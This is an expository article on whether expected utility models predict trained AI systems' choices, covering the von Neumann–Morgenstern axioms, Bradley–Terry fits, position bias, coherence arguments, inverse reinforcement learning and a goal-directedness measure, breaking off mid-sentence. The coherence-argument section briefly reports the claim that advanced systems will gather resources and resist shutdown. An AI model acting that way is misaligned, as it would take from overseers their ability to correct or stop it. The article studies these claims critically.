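# When expected utility models predict the behavior of trained AI systems

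## What it means to model a trained system as an expected utility maximizer

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It describes a chooser with two sets of numbers. Utilities measure how much the chooser prefers one outcome to another, and probabilities give the chance of each outcome under each option. The chooser takes the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with people in mind. In the 2020s researchers began to apply it to trained AI systems, mostly large language models, which generate text after training on huge amounts of writing, and reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

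Researchers usually offer a system many choices, search for the utilities that best account for them, and check whether those utilities also predict choices left out of the search. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs and an unlimited number of gambles, but if one utility function lies behind the choices, 500 numbers describe all of them. This would be valuable because nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a person who hands decisions to a language model cannot say in advance what they want in every unforeseen case, so the model's default tendencies determine what it does in those cases. A good utility model would let someone predict those tendencies, but a bad one would give confident, wrong predictions in cases nobody had checked.

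### Preferences, gambles and the four axioms

To prefer A to B is to find A more desirable or more worth choosing. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If someone can put a finite list of outcomes in order, ties allowed, such a function always exists, and any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. Because these numbers represent only order, their averages can't be used to rank gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example in which one coin flip is between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. If the top outcome is renumbered from 5 to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second flip now averages 5 and looks better.

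To get distances between outcomes, decision theorists use gambles (also called lotteries), options that lead to different outcomes with given probabilities. Suppose a traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Bangkok must then sit at 0.75, since that is the gamble's expected utility:

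EU(gamble) = p₁·u(outcome 1) + p₂·u(outcome 2) + … = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75

The choice of zero and unit is free, as with temperature scales, and everything else follows from the traveler's choices.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow this treatment. They needed four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. Offered a kayak or a piano, the chooser can rank them or call it a tie.
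- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice prefers tea to juice.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill accept a tiny risk of death for a small gain, so even death does not outweigh every probability.
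- Independence: mixing two options with the same third outcome, at the same probability, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

A chooser satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value its choices always maximize. The chooser does not have to compute anything for the theorem to hold, and separate theorems cover how much a fitted utility function can prove about the chooser. The theorem also applies only to gambles with known odds. Outside the laboratory, the chooser has to supply the probabilities too. Leonard Savage's 1954 extension of the theory recovers both beliefs and utilities from choices, but it requires stronger axioms. A wrong prediction about an AI system may therefore come from wrong utilities or from a wrong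 guess about what the system considers likely.

Philosophers mostly treat expected utility theory as a standard for how one ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to that standard: infinite values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Whether a trained system chooses as the theory prescribes is an empirical question.

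### Reward, fitted utility and internal goal

People use phrases like "what the system wants" for three different things. The reward is the number the training procedure uses to adjust the system. A fitted utility function is a researcher's summary of the system's choices. An internal goal, if there is one, is a representation inside the network that helps cause those choices.

A warehouse robot might be trained with a reward for each parcel it loads onto a truck, with the trucks always parked at the north door. A utility function that counts parcels on trucks would fit its behavior, and so would one that counts parcels at the north door. The network itself might represent trucks or the north door, or it might have no goal at all, only habits that happened to work. These possibilities all predict the same behavior during training, but they can predict different behavior when a truck is parked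 at the south door.

With language models, the confusion often starts with the reward model, a second network that developers train to predict human ratings and then use to train the language model. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) warns against mistaking the reward model for the language model's own values. It also reports that in larger language models, linear probes (simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity) predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This is evidence that the network contains information that predicts its choices, but weaker evidence that it uses that information to choose. Testing whether it does would mean altering the activity and checking whether the choices change accordingly.

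Training objectives can also affect behavior in ways that no list of valued outcomes would suggest. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The likely reason is that the number 30 is more common in written text, and the model was trained mainly to predict text. Predicting the model's answers therefore requires knowing about its tendency to say 30, which nobody would include in a utility function for a counting task.

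### Why real choices need a model of noise

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Developers usually have the model draw each word at random from a probability distribution, and small changes in wording or in the order of the options can shift that distribution. The axioms, read strictly, don't allow for this, so a single unexplained reversal would count against any utility function that gives the two options different values. One fix is to count A as weakly preferred to B when the chooser picks A at least half the time. *CurmElo*, a paper on preference rankings, credits this approach to Block and Marschak.

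Random utility models go further and describe where the reversals come from. The chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the highest total. In the Thurstonian model, which goes back to L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927, the noise follows a normal distribution. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and a spread σ, and the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

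where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome a single score s:

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928 for chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian models usually give very similar fits in practice. The Thurstonian model also lets σ differ between outcomes, which helps when the system judges some outcomes much less steadily than others. Researchers fit either model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable.

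Before a language model emits a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every word it could emit, and a standard rule called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is exactly a random utility model, because it gives the same probabilities as adding noise from a bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, to each logit and choosing the word with the largest total. If the only possible answers are "A" and "B", the result is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logits divided by the sampling temperature (a setting for randomness) as scores. This equivalence holds within one prompt. A single utility function also requires an outcome to keep the same score when another prompt pairs it with something else, which the equivalence does not guarantee.

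### A worked example: errors near indifference

Suppose a system chooses between three ways to spend a city's money: a hospital scanner, library books and park benches. Their true Bradley–Terry scores are 2.0, 0.2 and 0. For comparison, the last column gives the Thurstonian prediction, using these scores as means and a spread of 1.2 for every outcome.

| Choice | Difference in score | Bradley–Terry | Thurstonian |
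|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner over benches | 2.0 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Scanner over books | 1.8 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Books over benches | 0.2 | 55.0% | 54.7% |

Even a researcher who knew the exact scores could do no better than predict that the system will choose the higher-scoring outcome in each pair. On a test set with equal numbers of all three pairs, that prediction is right 76% of the time, and books against benches accounts for 63% of the mistakes. With the same system and utility function, accuracy rises to 87% if the test set contains only pairs with the scanner and falls to 55%, barely better than chance, if it contains only books against benches. Held-out accuracy, the share of choices not used in fitting that the model predicts correctly, therefore depends heavily on how far apart the tested outcomes' scores are.

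Accuracy also depends on the noise. Multiplying all three scores by three makes the system's choices less random without changing the ranking or the relative distances between scores, and it raises accuracy on the equal mix from 76% to 88%. One model may therefore get a higher figure than another because its answers are steadier, not because its preferences are better ordered.

Some studies ask each question several times and score the fit against the majority answer. This removes much of the noise when the two options' utilities are far apart, but little when they are close. With eleven repetitions, the majority answer would contradict the true ranking about 0.2% of the time for scanner against books and 37% of the time for books against benches.

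A utility model's accuracy on held-out choices depends partly on how the pairs were selected. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, tested several ways of selecting pairs, including methods that treat the closest pairs as the most informative. Those methods make sense for building a ranking, since repeating a comparison with a clear winner adds little information. But close pairs are harder to predict, so accuracy on choices held out from such a procedure is not comparable to accuracy on randomly drawn pairs.

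People show the pattern that random utility predicts. A review passage in *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* describes errors as more likely, and larger, when options are similar in value. But closeness in value leaves much of people's inconsistency unexplained. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, a study of people choosing from continuous sets of options, an index of choice difficulty correlated with inconsistency in the expected direction but explained only about 1.4% of its variation.

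When a language model is nearly indifferent between options, its choice often depends systematically on details such as their order or labels. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models acting as judges favor answers based on their position in the prompt, most strongly when the answers are close in quality. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investment portfolios labeled A and B. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-4o gave one label over 99%.

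In the three-outcome example, such a bias might add 1.0 to the score of whichever option comes first. The system would then pick books over benches 77% of the time when books come first and 31% when they come second, so the order determines which it appears to prefer. It would usually pick the scanner over the benches in either order, 95% of the time when the scanner comes first and 73% when it comes second. To correct for the bias, Buchanan and Foster ask in both orders, take the logit gap between label A and label B in each, and halve the difference between the two gaps. Here the gaps are 1.2 and 0.8, and half the difference is 0.2, the true difference in score between books and benches. The correction is exact only if the bias is the same size in both orders.

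### Four ways a fit can fail

A utility model can be useful even if it is wrong. Ku and colleagues argue this about ideal models in general, because a system that follows an ideal only roughly is easier to understand once we can see where it departs from that ideal. But there are different kinds of departure, and we can't tell from low accuracy alone which kind is present.

A system's choices may not fit any single ranking. Suppose it picks the scanner over books 80% of the time, books over benches 80% of the time, and benches over the scanner 80% of the time. Any ranking gets at least one pair backwards and predicts at most 60% of choices. By symmetry, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outcomes the same score, as it would for a system that was indifferent among them, so only the raw choices distinguish the two cases. Cycles like this can arise when each comparison emphasizes a different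 feature, as when a buyer choosing among three cars compares one pair on speed, another on safety and the third on looks. Incompleteness is harder to detect, because a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" forces an answer even where the system has no settled preference. An answer for every pair is therefore little evidence that the system's preferences are complete.

A ranking can also exist while expected utility fails for gambles. The standard example is due to the French economist Maurice Allais. In a version with 100 lottery tickets, many people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a gamble with 33 tickets for 2,500, 66 tickets for 2,400 and one for nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for 2,500 to 34 tickets for 2,400, with nothing on the remaining tickets in each case. Set the utility of nothing at zero. The sure-thing choice requires

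u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.66·u(2,400), which means 0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500)

and the other choice requires 0.33·u(2,500) > 0.34·u(2,400). No utility function can satisfy both, however much data the researcher collects. The preferences violate independence, though these people rank the sums of money themselves in perfect order.

Sometimes the expected utility form is right but the fitted utilities are wrong. This is easy to miss because a fit can order every pair of outcomes correctly and still misjudge the distances between them. If the true utilities of scanner, books and benches are 2.0, 1.5 and 0, a fit that puts books at 0.2 still ranks all three correctly. But when the choice is between books for certain and a coin flip between scanner and benches, the fit predicts the flip (1.0 against 0.2), while the system takes the books (1.5 against 1.0). Too few comparisons or an uncorrected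 position bias could cause such an error. A subtler cause is that Bradley–Terry scores measure how reliably a system picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure how it trades outcomes off in gambles. No theorem guarantees that the two scales agree. Buchanan and Foster have to assume that logits rise linearly with utility, at the same rate in every prompt. Better data can fix this kind of failure, unlike the one in the Allais case, and choices between gambles are the most direct data to add.

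Finally, a fit can be accurate in the test and fail elsewhere. The prompt, format and sampling used to elicit the choices may have shaped the recorded preferences. Ku and colleagues cite work in which language models choose gambles almost perfectly by expected value when they reason step by step, but choose noisily and sometimes ignore the probabilities when they answer immediately. A utility function fitted to one way of answering may therefore not predict the other. Changing the task can matter as much as changing the format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven language models in four domains: religions, animals, countries and policies. The 28 fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% at worst, and the transitivity checks passed. The paper is nonetheless about a gap between those utilities and what the models did in other experiments.

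## What a good fit can prove in theory

When one utility function predicts most of a system's held-out choices, people may also infer that the system pursues goals and that more capable systems will fit the theory even better. Writers on AI risk argued for both claims long before anyone fitted utilities to a language model. Their argument starts from what can happen to an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

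### Money pumps and dominated strategies

Suppose a city's purchasing system prefers a hospital scanner to library books, books to park benches, and benches to the scanner, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the swap. It starts with the scanner. A trader offers benches for the scanner plus a dollar, then books for the benches plus a dollar, then the scanner for the books plus a dollar. The system accepts every offer and ends up with the scanner again, three dollars poorer. Decision theorists call this a money pump. It is an example of a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does better in at least one respect the chooser cares about and worse in none.

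The coherence argument generalizes from such cases. It holds that a system is liable to follow dominated strategies unless its choices can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and that sufficiently advanced systems will not follow dominated strategies, so they will be representable as expected utility maximizers. Proponents typically add that such systems will have goals, gather resources and resist shutdown. Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from avoiding such losses instead of from axioms.

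### Why any behavior fits some utility function

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah disputed the inference from expected utility maximization to goals. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, summarizes his argument as two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. The reply accepts the argument as technically sound but says Shah overlooks a connection between the two ideas.

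Suppose a delivery robot parks each night at depot A or depot B, and over three nights it parks at A, then B, then B. This is one of eight possible histories. If we assign utility 1 to this history and 0 to the other seven, the robot has maximized utility. We could do the same for any of the eight, so this method predicts nothing. After two nights, a function that assigns 1 only to A-B-A fits the record as well as one that assigns 1 only to A-B-B, but they predict different depots for the third night.

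If we restrict the utility function so that each night at A adds one fixed amount and each night at B adds a different one, only A-A-A and B-B-B can maximize it. The first night then predicts the next two. If the robot parks at A and then at B, we can reject the hypothesis that it prefers one depot.

Knowing what the robot would do in every situation, rather than just what it did on three nights, doesn't help. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for whatever action the agent takes in a given state and 0 for every other action. An agent that maximizes its immediate reward under this function will behave exactly as observed, whatever that behavior was.

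The trick can also work with gambles. The Allais preferences fit expected utility if getting nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars counts as a different outcome from simply getting nothing. Suppose the utilities are 25 for 2,500 dollars, 24 for 2,400 dollars, 0 for simply getting nothing and −10 for getting nothing after turning down the sure 2,400. The sure option then has an expected utility of 24, against 23.99 for the gamble. In the other pair, a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars has an expected utility of 8.25, against 8.16 for a 34% chance of 2,400, so both choices maximize expected utility.

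A fit is therefore informative only to the extent that the researcher has restricted what the utility function can depend on. A study that lists 500 outcomes and requires each to have the same utility in every question imposes a strong restriction, so the model could have failed to fit. For choices among bundles of goods within a budget, Afriat's theorem gives the exact condition the choices must meet for the model to fit.

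Defenders of the coherence argument reply that there are restrictions in practice that the theorems lack. Developers mostly train systems on results. A training process that scores where a robot ends up will penalize driving in circles, even though some utility function over histories ranks the circles highest. John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) includes a restriction of this kind by assuming a deterministic world in which value depends on the state at some final time. In that world, a system that trades in a circle and finishes with less money has reached a worse final state than it could have. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) also argues against Shah, but it claims only that there is a force toward such behavior, not a logical guarantee of it.

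It is reasonable to claim that there is a force, but its strength depends on facts about training that no representation theorem contains. The two camps agree on the mathematics but disagree about how far training pushes systems to care about outcomes, rather than the actions they take or how they reach those outcomes.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument. He reviewed the results that writers on AI cite as coherence theorems and found none showing that a system must maximize expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems give conditions under which preferences have an expected utility representation, but dominated strategies don't appear in them. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest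 because it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the weak point because it rules out preferential gaps, in which a chooser has no preference between two options and still has none when one is slightly improved. Someone who is merely indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. But in Thornley's example, someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with a dollar bill. No utility function can represent this gap, because equal utilities would make the dollar decisive.

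One money pump targets gaps in preferences. A person who has the egg might swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because they have no preference between the options in either swap. They end up a dollar poorer, but their preferences didn't force the second swap. Thornley proposes preventing the loss with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. If strict preferences are transitive and the chooser can foresee the offers and its own later choices, this policy never requires acting against a preference. Johan Gustafsson has constructed money pumps for the other three axioms, but these assume completeness, so Thornley's policy threatens those arguments too.

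Commenters on the post objected that a system that remembers what it turned down will come to look, from the outside, as if it has complete preferences. Thornley answered that an observer can't tell whether behavior is dominated without first deciding what the preferences are about. A system that pays to go from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavors, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. This is the same problem Shah raised, and it affects both defenders and critics.

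Wentworth and a co-author give the most developed defense in *Why Not Subagents*. They argue that a system with gaps in its preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to filling them. In their example, two people share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others.

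Suppose that half the time John and David hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they sign a contract to accept both swaps, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. The contract keeps the share of anchovy the same and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer. If the offers are not equally common, a randomized contract can still keep the share of anchovy the same. For example, if the anchovy offer comes a quarter of the time and the pepperoni offer three quarters, they would accept every anchovy offer and a random third of the pepperoni offers.

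The argument depends on a stronger standard than the one behind money pumps. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* states that the system must also not pass up certain gains. A trader who refuses to give a mushroom for a pepper, and also refuses to give a pepper for two mushrooms, loses nothing. But a trader who started with one pepper and accepted both trades would end up with a pepper and a mushroom. Wentworth and the co-author also list weak points in their argument. The two eaters ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, they must agree on how likely each offer is, and the value of holding a given pizza may change as time runs out. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and leave a rigorous version to others.

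Theory gives some reason to expect pressure toward complete preferences, but it doesn't prove that capable systems will have them. Researchers can look for gaps by adding a small bonus to one of two options that a system picks about equally often. If the bonus barely changes the system's choices, its preferences may have a gap there. A very noisy chooser would also barely respond, so researchers need to try the same bonus on other pairs to see whether it usually changes the choices.

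### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even a complete record of a system's behavior doesn't settle what the system is trying to do. A chess program that loses every game might have the goal of winning and play badly, or have the goal of losing and play well. Both descriptions fit every game so far, but they predict different results if the program is given more time to think. With the goal of winning, it would start to win, and with the goal of losing, it would lose more efficiently.

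Armstrong and Mindermann split behavior into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a way of acting. The planner contains all of the agent's competence and biases. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behavior no matter what reward function it receives. They also use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show how badly someone could do when acting on the agent's behalf without knowing its reward function. Whatever that person does, some reward function compatible with the agent's behavior makes the shortfall from the best achievable reward at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

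Scientists usually choose among hypotheses that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together, and they find that it favors the wrong pairs. Three degenerate pairs are about as short as any pair can be, because each is easy to build from the behavior itself:

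- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the agent takes;
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each action the agent takes.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite. If a planner and a reward explain the behavior, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward, and their description is only two minus signs longer. Finally, they conjecture, with supporting examples, that the pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify every bias exactly, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

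The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its proofs don't depend on the agent being human. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem in general. An assumption about how the agent makes mistakes does help, but the data can't supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Every random utility fit makes one, since it treats reversals as noise around a fixed utility. The correction for position bias that Buchanan and Foster use also makes one. It counts a model's tendency to choose the label "A" as an error, although the choices alone would equally support a preference for the letter A. Treating the tendency as an error is surely sensible, but that interpretation comes from the researcher.

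### Inferring rewards with the wrong model of the agent

Researchers who make such an assumption will usually get it somewhat wrong. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have worked out how much these errors matter in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to recover an agent's reward function from its behavior over many steps. Methods in this field mostly assume that the agent always takes a best action (optimality), takes actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value (Boltzmann rationality), or maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly (maximal causal entropy).

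Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a researcher with unlimited data would infer under each model if the agent in fact follows another. Boltzmann rationality tolerates the most error. If the researcher is wrong only about the amount of noise, the inferred reward still ranks all policies (complete rules for acting) correctly. If the agent is not Boltzmann-rational, but takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, the inferred reward still identifies the best policies, though it may misorder the rest. The optimality model tolerates no error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for the third model, under which the inferred reward ranks policies correctly if the weight on randomness is wrong, but not under any other error.

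None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose an agent correctly takes a prize worth 10 now over a prize worth 15 in five steps, because its true discount factor is 0.9 and the later prize is worth only 8.9 today. A researcher who assumes 0.99 will conclude from this choice that the later prize can't be worth more than 10.5 when it arrives, and might well put it below 10. In that case, the researcher will wrongly predict that the agent takes the prize worth 10 when both are available at once. Skalse and Abate call the result surprising, because researchers tend to pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

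Wrong assumptions about how the world responds to actions cause similar problems, even if the model of the agent is right. Behavior contains no information about the reward for transitions that never happen. For example, the warehouse robot's behavior in training is compatible with any reward for loading a truck at the south door. Skalse and Abate conclude that no standard model can guarantee that an inferred reward will carry over to an environment with different dynamics. A change in the starting position alone does not cause this problem.

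These theorems concern exact agreement. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They had earlier expected nearly correct assumptions to give nearly correct rankings. They measured error with a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Comparing the functions number by number would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the behavior.

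The theorems describe possibilities that a researcher can't rule out without outside knowledge about the reward, but such knowledge can eliminate many of them. For example, if only one transition carries reward, a wrong discount rate no longer matters, because discounting doesn't change which policies are best.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent has a goal and infers what it is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure the extent to which a system has a goal at all. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing goals to something is justified insofar as it helps predict what the thing does. The proposed measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behavior by supposing that it pursues a given utility function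 than by supposing that it acts at random.

Their running example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose the decision (which way to move), the target (whether the mouse gets the cheese) and a utility function on the target, here +1 for cheese and −1 for none.
2. For every level of average utility that some policy could reach, take the most random policy that reaches it. This allows for every degree of competence without assuming anything further. For the mouse, these policies move toward the cheese with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2β)), where β measures competence.
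3. Find the β that best predicts the actual mouse. It is about 0.69, which gives the correct 80%.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy assigns to the mouse's moves, −0.50, and subtract the same figure for a coin flip, −0.69.

The mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way decision, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. In general, with n options at each decision,

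MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ log π_β(action taken) − log(1/n) ]

where π_β is the policy with competence β and the sum runs over all decisions. In a single two-way choice, π_β is the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the expected utilities as scores, so MEG is the gain in log-likelihood over guessing.

The measure has several sensible properties. Multiplying the utility function by a constant leaves MEG unchanged, because β adjusts to compensate. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. Longer problems allow higher scores, since they offer more opportunities to see evidence of a goal. Less intuitively, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. This is the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-flipped pairs, but here the direction is easy to read from whether the mouse does better or worse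 than chance. When nobody knows the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of functions for the one with the highest score.

They tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent must cross from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on a cliff along the top edge, while wind blows it one square up 30% of the time. In one experiment, as they replaced more of a good policy's moves with random ones, MEG fell toward zero, both for the true reward and for the best-fitting utility function found with a small neural network.

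The other experiment kept the policies optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. MEG for the true reward fell because many policies do well on an easier task, so doing well is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing the reward. The best-fitting utility function kept a high score because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares, as if those squares in particular were its goal. That utility function described the behavior well but was wrong about the reward, and it would have misled anyone who used it to predict what the agent does when the nearest squares are blocked.

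The experiments are small, and the method requires running different policies in the environment, which takes substantial resources for large systems. The choice of target variables matters more for interpretation. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, and the class of functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The parking robot example has the same problem, which MacDermott and colleagues avoid by leaving actions out of the target. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would tell us little. A low score is also inconclusive, since the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

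Finally, MEG depends on which situations a policy encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A utility function might also predict well only because it correlates with the real goal in the situations tested. The paper leaves the problem of telling the two apart to future work, and suggests that changing the environment or examining the network's internals may help.

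### Three kinds of approximate maximizer

No trained system exactly maximizes any simple utility function, so the useful claim is that a system approximately maximizes one. "Approximately" can mean at least three things here, and they support different predictions. Suppose a system chooses among options with expected utilities of 10, 6 and 1.

A system is near-optimal on average if its expected utility, averaged over a stated set of situations, is within some amount ε of the maximum. If ε is 1 and the only situation is a choice between utilities of 10 and 6, a near-optimal system can choose the 6 up to a quarter of the time.

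A softmax (or Boltzmann-rational) chooser picks each option with probability proportional to exp(b × expected utility), where the precision b plays the same role as β in MEG. With b = 1, this system takes the 10 about 98% of the time.

A satisficer takes any option that reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 5, it may take the 6 every time.

The differences grow with the stakes. If we multiply all three utilities by 100 and leave the threshold at 5, the satisficer may take even the worst option and give up 900 in utility. The softmax chooser, with b still at 1, makes practically no mistakes.

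The softmax case is worth working through, because random utility fits assume something close to it. Let a system choose between two options whose expected utilities differ by d. It picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(bd)), and each time it does so it loses d. The expected loss is therefore

L(d) = d / (1 + exp(bd))

With b = 1 the figures are:

| Utility gap d | Chance of picking the worse option | Expected loss |
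|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.19 |
| 1.28 | 21.8% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |

Mistakes are common when the gap is small, but the system loses little from each one. As the gap grows, each mistake loses more but mistakes become very rare, so the average loss L peaks at an intermediate gap. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives (bd − 1)·exp(bd) = 1, which holds at bd ≈ 1.28, where the loss is about 0.28/b. This is the most the system can lose on average in a choice between two options, whatever the size of the gap.

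More options weaken the bound but don't remove it. Softmax maximizes expected utility plus 1/b times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness that is at most ln(n) for n options. Always taking the best option has zero entropy, so the expected utility of softmax is within ln(n)/b of the maximum. For a thousand options, that is about 6.9/b.

If systems worked this way, inconsistency in trivial choices would be no reason to expect it in important ones. This result requires b to stay fixed as the stakes rise, on a single utility scale that covers both small and large choices. If the noise instead grows in proportion to the gap, so that bd is always 1, the system picks the worse option 27% of the time at any stakes, and the expected loss rises in proportion to d. The softmax formula doesn't determine which case holds, so researchers have to test choices at different stakes. The bound also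 covers only losses from noise. A system that consistently maximizes a different utility function from the fitted one can lose the full d every time.

### States that training never visited

Training tends to deliver the first kind of approximation. A developer who reports that a system does nearly as well as possible is usually reporting an average over the situations in training or testing. If P(s) is the probability of situation s, the guarantee is

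Σ P(s) × loss(s) ≤ ε

Since no loss is negative, the loss in any one situation can be at most ε/P(s), and there is no limit where P(s) is zero. If ε = 0.01, a system that meets the standard can have a loss of at most 0.1 in a situation that makes up a tenth of training, but as much as 10,000 in one that comes up once in a million.

A softmax chooser with fixed precision and a system that is near-optimal in training might make the same choices in every test, with the same held-out accuracy and the same MEG. But the softmax chooser satisfies its bound in every situation, including new ones, while the other system might not satisfy any bound outside training.

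## Fitting one utility function to a language model's choices between outcomes

Only experiments can show whether a language model's choices fit a utility function restricted enough that its predictions could turn out wrong. *Utility Engineering*, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2025 and later published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, fitted one utility function to each of 23 language models, tested it on held-out choices and used it in several further experiments. The fit was good, especially for the more capable models. The further experiments are harder to interpret, and the results that drew the most attention, "exchange rates" between human lives, depend heavily on how the question is worded.

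### From 500 outcomes to 1,000 parameters

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". In each prompt, they presented two of these as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

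Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have been expensive, so they chose pairs adaptively:

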